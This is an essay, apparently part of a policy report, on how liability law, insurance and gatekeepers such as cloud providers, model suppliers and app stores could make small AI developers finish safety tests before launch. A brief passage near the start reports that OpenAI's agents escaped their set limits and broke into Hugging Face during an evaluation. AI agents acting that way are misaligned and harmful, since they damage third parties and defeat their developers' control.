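California's law has been in force since January 2026. Outsiders can easily check whether a large developer has published a framework and whether a report came out with each new model. They can't always tell which smaller companies the law covers, because developers don't have to publish their training computation and California keeps no public list. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act provide for public lists, but only of large frontier developers.

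Checking whether a company follows its own framework has proved harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 provides no auditor to settle such a dispute, and only the state's attorney general can sue for a fine.

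Incident reports are confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries, without company names, starting on 1 January 2027. The public has therefore had almost no official information about how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year.

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, counting loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents had clearly escaped the limits OpenAI set for them when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fitted another category. The most plausible is that of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

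## Consumer, product and liability law that applies at any size

A five-person company that sells a chatbot falls far below every threshold of computing power or revenue, but it still can't legally lie to its customers or sell them a dangerous product. The rules below matter most to smaller developers in the United States and the European Union, and they apply to companies of any size.

| Law | What triggers it | What can follow | Before or after harm |
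|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | A misleading claim, or a practice likely to injure customers | Orders to stop or to delete data and models; refunds; fines for breaking an order | Either, but usually after complaints |
| State consumer-protection laws | Much the same | Court orders, refunds, fines for each violation | Either, but usually after complaints |
| California SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | Lawsuits by injured users | Duties from launch, lawsuits after injury |
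| EU AI Act, bans | Any of nine forbidden practices | Withdrawal from sale, fines | Before |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Use in a sensitive area such as hiring | Checks before sale, withdrawal, fines | Before |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product that hurts someone or damages private property or data | Compensation, even if the company was careful | After |

### False claims and unfair practices

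The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because the injury only has to be likely, the agency can act before anyone gets hurt.

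Most of the FTC's cases against small AI companies have been about false advertising. *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Launches Operation AI Comply* describes five cases from 2024, including one against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 to settle. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited independent testing that put it at 53% on general text. Air AI settled in March 2026 over what the FTC called false promises about earnings and refunds. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) reports that the company can no longer market business opportunities. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but according to CFO Dive, the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay, and the operators will pay $50,000.

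The FTC has become less willing to act against a product that other people might misuse. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering that feature. The FTC later reopened the case and set the order aside, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the law does not forbid a product merely because someone might use it to deceive others. A developer whose model could help a criminal probably faces little risk of FTC action at present if it has made no false claims about the model.

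Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. It still pursues companies that make exaggerated claims. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three new cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for allegedly misdescribing an "Active Listening" advertising service. The agency has also begun to ask about safety, but the subpoenas reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) went to two of the largest developers.

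For smaller developers, the law against deception mainly enforces their own promises. A company misleads its customers if it advertises outside testing of every release and then skips a test to launch sooner, but not if it never mentioned testing. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete safety claims from the company's website, so the law works best where buyers insist on written claims.

The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. DLA Piper (2026) notes that without a settlement in the Cox case, the agency would have had to win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue in federal court for money. State attorneys general can often seek money in fewer steps. California's can ask a court for up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law without an earlier order.

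In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. A company would need about 300,000 independent trials without a severe error to support that claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but it agreed to tell customers how it calculated its figures and what harm its product could do.

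State and federal enforcers can also make conflicting demands. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed FTC policy under which a company that steers its model's answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could be deceiving consumers. A large company can pay lawyers to work out how to handle the conflict, but a ten-person company may stop selling in Colorado.

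### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most video game characters. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They can't run the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish that procedure. It must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

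If an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more, plus legal fees. A family can therefore bring a case against a small company that no agency has time to pursue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure, but it relies on the state attorney general for enforcement, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

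The main weakness of SB 243 is that its protections for children apply only when the operator "knows" a user is a minor. Character.AI took users' word for their age until late 2025, and a company that still does so could argue that it did not know which users were children. SB 243 also doesn't require an operator to test whether its suicide procedure works before launch. A stricter California bill would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or doing certain other harmful things. Companies would have found it hard to show that their chatbots met this standard without testing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

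### The EU AI Act's bans and high-risk duties

The parts of the EU AI Act that depend on how people use a system apply to companies of any size. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and reading emotions at work or school. The ninth, which covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, applies from 2 December 2026. Most of these bans do little to counter pressure to release, because they cover products nobody should sell rather than good products that need more testing.

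The high-risk duties fit the problem much better. They cover AI used for tasks such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, test its accuracy and security, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. For most of these uses the provider checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to confirm that it finished the tests.

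These duties are not yet in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The law firm Cobalt gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules. If Larkmoor, the invented company whose assistant sorts referral letters, sold its product in Europe, the later date might apply, because software that ranks patients by urgency can count as a medical device. A companion chatbot is not on the high-risk list, but its provider must tell users that it is AI.

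*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. A company without a quality-management system would probably also have to pay for one, which the 2021 study for the Commission put at €193,000 or more. The fines are modest for a small company. One with €10 million in turnover would risk at most €700,000 (7%) for a banned practice and €300,000 (3%) for breaking the high-risk rules. National authorities can also order a product off the market, and a start-up that launched early to impress investors would probably fear that more than a fine.

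### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It covers products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026. A person hurt by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

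The directive replaces a 1985 law, and several of its rules help people who would otherwise struggle to prove a case against a software company:

- A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses, unless the company proves otherwise.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties could eventually count as such rules.
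- A company that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale, including those due to a missing safety update.
- No contract can limit what the company owes to the injured person.

Smaller developers get little special treatment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it also counts as the manufacturer. This could include a company that retrains a model and weakens its safeguards, however little computation it used, whereas laws with computing thresholds mostly don't cover such a company. A very small supplier can agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover compensation from it, but an injured person can still sue the supplier.

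The European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. According to the directive's introduction, information, including bare source code, is not a product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a file of model weights is software or information. A company that publishes weights and sells nothing that runs on them would benefit most if they were classed as information.

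The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, or damage to property used only for work. Suppose a criminal uses a start-up's model to shut down hospitals, as in the earlier example. Injured patients could sue the start-up, but they would have to persuade a court that weak safeguards made the model defective. If they succeeded, the criminal's involvement would not reduce what the start-up owed them. The hospitals could not use the directive to recover their lost income, so the start-up might owe far less than the $5 billion of harm it helped to cause.

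EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. In September 2026 the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) found that three had finished and twelve had draft legislation. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so the old rules may still apply in any country that misses the deadline.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked in October 2026 for a new law, and that a Green member wanted it to cover harm during development and testing. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the case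 for covering tests, because OpenAI's agents caused the harm during an evaluation rather than through a product on sale.

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court will review that ruling.

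### Few enforcers and many companies

The FTC planned for about 1,100 employees in its 2026 budget. They also police mergers, scams, privacy and ordinary advertising, and roughly half work on competition. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,073 American AI companies that received their first large investment in 2024. Three deceptive-marketing cases in ten months is fewer than four a year, or about one for every 300 of those companies, not counting older ones.

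The comparison is crude because an agency does not choose its cases at random, and a company that causes a public disaster is much more likely to attract attention. A company that skips a test without causing visible harm has almost no chance of hearing from the FTC. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, though national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes growing doubts about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

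Lawsuits by injured people do not depend on the size of an agency, but an American lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to sue a company with no money.

### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He wrote that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. They therefore take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage.

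In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p of an accident that would do harm h. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, but can pay no more than its assets y, will choose the x that minimises x + p × min(y, h). The best x for society minimises x + p × h. A company that can pay in full chooses that x, but one with assets below h spends less on care. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends, and with few enough it spends nothing.

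For the start-up in the earlier example, y is $200 million and h is $5 billion, and its tests would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. It launches early because waiting would cost it $31 million and reduce its own expected losses by only $3 million.

The liability rule that courts apply also affects a company's incentive to take care. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Shavell shows that negligence gives a poor company a stronger reason to take care, because taking enough care removes its liability. If a court would treat launching without the tests as negligent, finishing them would remove the start-up's entire 2% risk of liability, rather than 1.5 points of it. The start-up would then wait if it had at least about $1.6 billion to lose, compared with about $2.1 billion under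 strict liability. It has $200 million, so it launches under either rule.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that the comparison between the two rules can change when care costs money, as safety tests do. The effect is small in this example because the tests cost only $1 million.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the start-up to insure against the full $5 billion before it launches. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $100 million (2% of $5 billion) for an early launch and $25 million (0.5%) after the tests. Waiting saves $75 million in premiums and costs $31 million, so the company waits. The table adds up the premium, the owners' expected loss from an incident and the cost of waiting.

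| Arrangement | Launch early | Wait for the tests | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $200 million to lose | $4 million | $32 million | Launch |
| Cover for the full $5 billion | $100 million | $56 million | Wait |
| Cover capped at $500 million | $14 million | $34.5 million | Launch |
| Full cover, but the insurer can't tell whether the company tested | $100 million | $131 million | Launch |

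If cover is capped at $500 million, waiting lowers the premium by only $7.5 million, from $10 million to $2.5 million. Even with the owners' own $3 million saving, that is far too little to make them wait. The cap would have to be about $1.9 billion before they did.

The last row shows the danger of an insurer charging every company the same premium. Testing then brings no discount, and because the policy pays for everything, the owners no longer fear losing the company. They have even less reason to test than they had without insurance. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full cover leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful each one is, and no care if they can't.

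An insurer could check whether a company finished its tests by asking for the dated reports that a careful buyer would want. Working out that the tests cut the risk from 2% to 0.5% would be much harder, because no AI company has yet caused a $5 billion disaster to learn from. But the insurer doesn't need a perfect estimate. The discount has to be more than $31 million, so the insurer has to recognise only about two-fifths of the tests' true benefit.

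Premiums could also keep newcomers out. The start-up has to find $25 million before it has sold anything, even if it does everything right. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers this a real drawback, since some people who can't afford the premium would do more good than harm. Firms may avoid the problem if they can borrow against their future profits. After waiting, the start-up has a 45% chance of being worth $200 million, or $90 million on average. Paying for the tests and the premium would leave $64 million of that, so an investor could sensibly lend it the money. Nothing would be left if insurers charged more than about three and a half times the expected loss.

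A rich company could avoid the premium by showing that it can pay claims itself, as many insurance laws allow, and this would give it an advantage over newcomers. Basing the required cover on the worst harm the product could cause would limit that advantage. If that harm were $50 million, the premium after testing would be only $250,000.

### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurers have recently been trying more to avoid AI risk than to sell cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system that creates text, images, audio, video or code. By July, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions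 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. The insurer Berkley had already introduced what Carrier Management (2026) calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

The law firm Fenwick notes that separate policies for technology errors and for data breaches could cover some AI failures that a software company's general liability policy excludes. But policies for technology errors often exclude physical injury, so a company like Larkmoor might not be covered by either its technology errors policy or its general liability policy if its assistant delays a patient's cancer treatment.

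Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did at first. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with an audit against its own safety standard. Shavell's result depends on this kind of link between premiums and care. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it.

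These policies cover failures that are fairly common, limited in size and easy to measure, while the danger in the start-up's case is rare and enormous. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company using AI, but not one developer's mistake that produced thousands of losses at once. Many application companies rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model could cause losses at many companies at once. In October 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some of its sources thought the amount was much lower. If OpenAI can't buy more than that, a law requiring a start-up to carry $5 billion of cover would in practice prevent the start-up from launching.

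The American nuclear industry has a way around this limit. Each plant's operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators have to contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. Smaller AI developers could not easily copy it, because most of them would have no money to contribute after a disaster.

### Minimum capital, other people's money and personal liability

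A government could require a developer to own a minimum amount before it launches a dangerous product. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't see how careful a company is, because the company still has its own money at stake. But the start-up would need to own about $2.1 billion to change its decision, even though the expected harm from its product after testing is only $25 million. Very few newcomers could meet that requirement, and it would keep out some careful ones.

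The law could instead make a richer company share the liability, such as a parent company or the supplier of the model. Shavell again makes this conditional on the richer company being able to see and control what the smaller one does. A supplier can often do both if it runs the model on its own computers, but can do neither if it has published the weights. The EU's directive already makes the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the product's manufacturer, unless the fault lay in the product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. Shared liability could lead suppliers to refuse small customers. Shavell also warns, citing later research, that companies facing such liability may keep less money in the business that could have to pay.

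Making founders pay personally changes little in this case. A founder who owns a fifth of the company gains about $5.6 million from launching early. If the founder also has $2 million in savings, the tests protect those savings against a 1.5% risk of loss, and that protection is worth $30,000. Prison or a ban from the industry might frighten the founder more. Enforcers do sometimes pursue individuals, as in Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI's founders and the FTC's settlement with Air AI's owners, though neither case involved a skipped safety test.

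The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk. A company that could never pay for a $5 billion disaster might be able to pay $50 million after a $1 million accident. The proposal works only if a small accident happens before the disaster does.

Shavell's last main alternative is to regulate safety directly, by requiring companies to take precautions before they operate. A fine for launching without the required tests only has to exceed what the owners gain by launching early, which is $28 million here, and the start-up could pay that. Deterrence then depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. If regulators could fine the company everything it owns, up to $200 million, inspectors would need to catch about one early launch in seven.

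## Conditions set by cloud providers, model suppliers, app stores and buyers

Inspectors are unlikely to catch one early launch in seven among hundreds of small companies they have never visited, but a few large businesses deal with those companies every day. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and Apple and Google run the app stores on almost every phone outside China. A gatekeeper is a business, like these, that can set conditions on a developer because the developer needs its goods or services.

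### When a gatekeeper works

In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the standard theory of when the law should make a gatekeeper responsible for other people's misconduct. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) quotes his four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must have too little incentive to stop it voluntarily. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere. Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

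A start-up that could never pay for a $5 billion disaster meets the condition about penalties. The others suggest four tests for any business that might police it:

1. Can it detect that a developer has skipped a safety practice?
2. Can it withhold something the developer needs?
3. Does it have a reason to act?
4. Would the developer struggle to replace it?

A business that passes all four tests may act without any new law, but Kraakman thought the law should compel a business to act if it fails only on motive.

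The test about replacement matters because a provider's threat to cut off a developer is much weaker if the developer can switch providers quickly. In the earlier example, the owners expected to gain $28 million by launching before they finished their tests. Suppose their cloud provider cuts off any company it catches doing this. If being cut off rules out the next funding round, the owners lose a 60% chance of $200 million, worth $120 million, and the provider has to catch about one early launch in four to deter them. But if they can move to another provider in two weeks, the interruption costs them less than $5 million, at $2.3 million a week, and they would launch early even if they knew they would be caught.

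### Cloud and chip suppliers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says cloud providers could help regulators by securing the systems they host, keeping records, checking what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which is often sufficient to detect a large training run. It can't normally see whether the customer tested the finished model, and searching the customer's files to find out would breach the confidentiality that businesses pay for.

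In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to check customers' identities, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that these bank-style checks could be burdensome, and that the proposal extended to businesses that only help to deliver web pages. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. The checks were for foreign customers, so they would not have provided any information about a start-up in California.

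The department has since gone much further with customers from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. On 19 November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, brought in a rule on advanced AI chips. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer them if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from those countries. Until then, American export controls had not stopped a data centre in a third country from renting such chips to a Chinese developer, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

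Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for training, those chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule can affect developers whose training runs are well below the European Union's main threshold. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the rule, because it counts them together. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

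Computing power is essential to Chinese developers. Moonshot reportedly expected its major releases to come half as often without overseas Nvidia chips. But BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to protect national security and close a way round existing export controls. A Chinese developer that finishes every safety test faces the same restriction as one that runs none. The rule shows that a government can put pressure on companies it can't inspect by regulating their suppliers, though it is too early to know how well data centres will comply.

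Chip sellers have similar duties. A January 2026 rule lets them seek case-by-case approval to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China only if they meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Most smaller developers are much harder to influence through the computing power they rent. A company adapting an existing model with 10²³ operations can rent 100 chips for a month from any of dozens of providers, none of which would have much reason to notice.

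### Suppliers of models

An application company usually sends its users' requests to the model supplier's computers, so the supplier can look for signs of misuse and cut off access almost at once. This makes the supplier best placed to enforce conditions on such companies.

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had found that FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. The bear's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

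FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent a week reviewing them and put them back on sale during the Christmas shopping season. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reported that customers could again choose OpenAI models for the bear, including the new GPT-5.1. FoloToy had little need to look for another supplier, because customers had also been able to choose a model from Mistral. In PIRG's tests, the Mistral model gave tips on finding knives and pills.

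It isn't clear whether OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's access to its models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that in March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG the access was still revoked, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, or opened an account under another name. OpenAI revoked its access only after outsiders had tested a toy already on sale.

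PIRG also tried signing up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then made a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google bans the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

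A supplier that asks developers on a form whether they make children's products can start its checks with those that say yes. Developers can lie, but a false answer gives the supplier a clear reason to close the account. OpenAI says it runs automatic checks for harm to minors. These may catch some bad conversations, but they can't show whether a toymaker tested its product before selling it.

### Platforms that host open weights

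A developer that adapts an existing model can run it without anyone's permission once it has downloaded the weights, so a usage policy is hard to enforce against it. The next chance to intervene comes if the developer publishes its version on a platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which specialises in image models. The platform could require a test report before accepting a strong model. It could also compare the new model's refusals with the original's, a fairly inexpensive way to check whether the extra training had removed safeguards.

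Sites that host AI models have mostly acted after the models were already available to download. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on a message board full of racist posts, after it had been downloaded more than 1,000 times. Civitai banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that by July users had moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

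Music companies had the same trouble with file sharing. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing programs removed the central services that a court could once have shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to programmers and demand software that they could alter or recall after installation. Nobody can recall published weights, so a condition on open weights has to apply before the first download.

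### App stores

Apple and Google review apps before accepting them, which is the right time to ask for evidence of testing. But they have poorly enforced a much simpler rule, their ban on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026).

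Apple then said it had removed 28 of the apps, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026), though Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) puts the figure at 24. Google suspended several. A second *TTP Report* (April 2026) found that the stores were still approving some of these apps and sometimes led users to them through their own search suggestions and advertisements. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple removed another 15 and Google seven, and that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

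Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress" were enough to find this kind of software, so difficulty detecting it doesn't explain why the stores carried it. The stores may have earned money by leaving the apps up, since they keep up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, according to Android Authority. But the Tech Transparency Project put the January apps' total revenue at $117 million, which would give the two stores at most about $35 million between them. That is very little for companies of their size, so I suspect the apps stayed up more because removing them was a low priority than because the stores wanted the money.

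Being large may also protect a developer from enforcement. According to AppleWorld.Today, Apple threatened to remove xAI's Grok over sexual deepfakes but did not. An app store that required proof of safety testing might well enforce the rule against a ten-person company but hesitate to enforce it against a famous one.

### Corporate and government buyers

Buyers have the most reason to ask about faults that would hurt their own patients or customers, and their conditions apply only to companies that want their business. A company that sells companion chatbots to teenagers, for example, does not have to meet a hospital's conditions.

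Governments can influence more developers than other buyers can because they buy so much. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts involving sensitive information to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate that costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds. Governments could similarly require an outside test of the version of an AI product they are being offered. So far, the best-known government refusals to use AI products have been for reasons other than safety testing. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from its government's systems and devices in February 2025 over national security.

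A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop limits on the military use of its models, and declared the company a supply-chain risk when Anthropic refused. A small developer that depended on one such customer would find it much harder to refuse.

### Investors

Investors see more of a small company than most outsiders do, and they supply money that is hard to replace when cash is short. In November 2023 more than 30 venture-capital firms backed voluntary commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, to encourage start-ups to assess risks and test their products. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no investor appears to have publicly withheld money from an AI start-up over an unfinished safety test.

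Investors have less reason to insist on the tests because they share in whatever the company gains by hurrying. A fund that owns a fifth of the start-up in the example would gain about $5.6 million from an early launch. Suppose it also holds $1 billion of shares in other AI companies, and a disaster would cut their value by a fifth, or $200 million. The tests lower the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, which reduces the fund's expected loss by $3 million, so the fund still does better if the start-up launches early.

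Even a minority of investors could remove the incentive to launch early if they insisted on finished tests. Suppose a quarter of the likely investors refused to back a company that had launched early, and its chance of closing the round fell in proportion, from 60% to 45%. The owners would then gain nothing by hurrying.

### Which developers each gatekeeper can reach

| Gatekeeper | Model trainer | Model adapter | Application company |
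|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Strong, because training needs many chips for a long time | Weak, because small jobs are easy to move | Weak, unless it runs its own model |
| Model suppliers | Weak, except against copying a model's answers | None once it has the weights | Strong, if no other supplier will do |
| Hosts of open weights | Moderate before release, none afterwards | Moderate before release, none afterwards | Weak |
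| App stores | Only for its own phone apps | Only for its own phone apps | Strong for phone apps, none for websites |
| Corporate and government buyers | Strong if it sells to them | Strong if it sells to them | Strong for business products, none for consumer products |
| Investors | Strong while it needs money | Strong while it needs money | Strong while it needs money |

The table shows how much pressure each business could apply, which is often far more than it does. These businesses have the least power over a developer that adapts existing models and sells to consumers through its own website. Such a developer can choose among many cloud providers, needs no model supplier or app store, and has no large buyer. Apart from its investors, its card payment processor may be the only business that could stop it, as Civitai found.

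### Suppliers that compete with their customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models to application companies and also compete with those companies. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf, a start-up with a popular programming tool, got less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

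Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure. But a supplier could do the same thing to a rival and cite safety, and the rival would struggle to prove the real reason. The motives can also be mixed. Large labs commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, which makes it harder to distill dangerous abilities and also protects the labs' sales.

### Common terms, appeals and legal duties

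If each supplier writes its own conditions, a careless developer can choose the supplier with the easiest ones. Common minimum terms would give developers less reason to switch suppliers. Suppliers could all ask for the developer's legal identity, the intended users and the actions the product can take without a person's approval. For products that serve children, handle medical records or move money, they could also ask for dated results from an outside test of the final version.

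Visa, Mastercard and other card companies already set a similar condition. They require every business that takes their cards, however small, to follow a shared data-security standard. But Verizon reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed fully complied in 2019.

Competition law is one obstacle, because rivals that agree on which customers to refuse can be engaging in an illegal boycott. To avoid this, a public body could write the terms and let each supplier decide which customers to refuse. Strict terms could also backfire by driving developers to open-weight models, where no supplier sees what they do. This is a good reason to keep the terms short and reserve the expensive ones for risky products.

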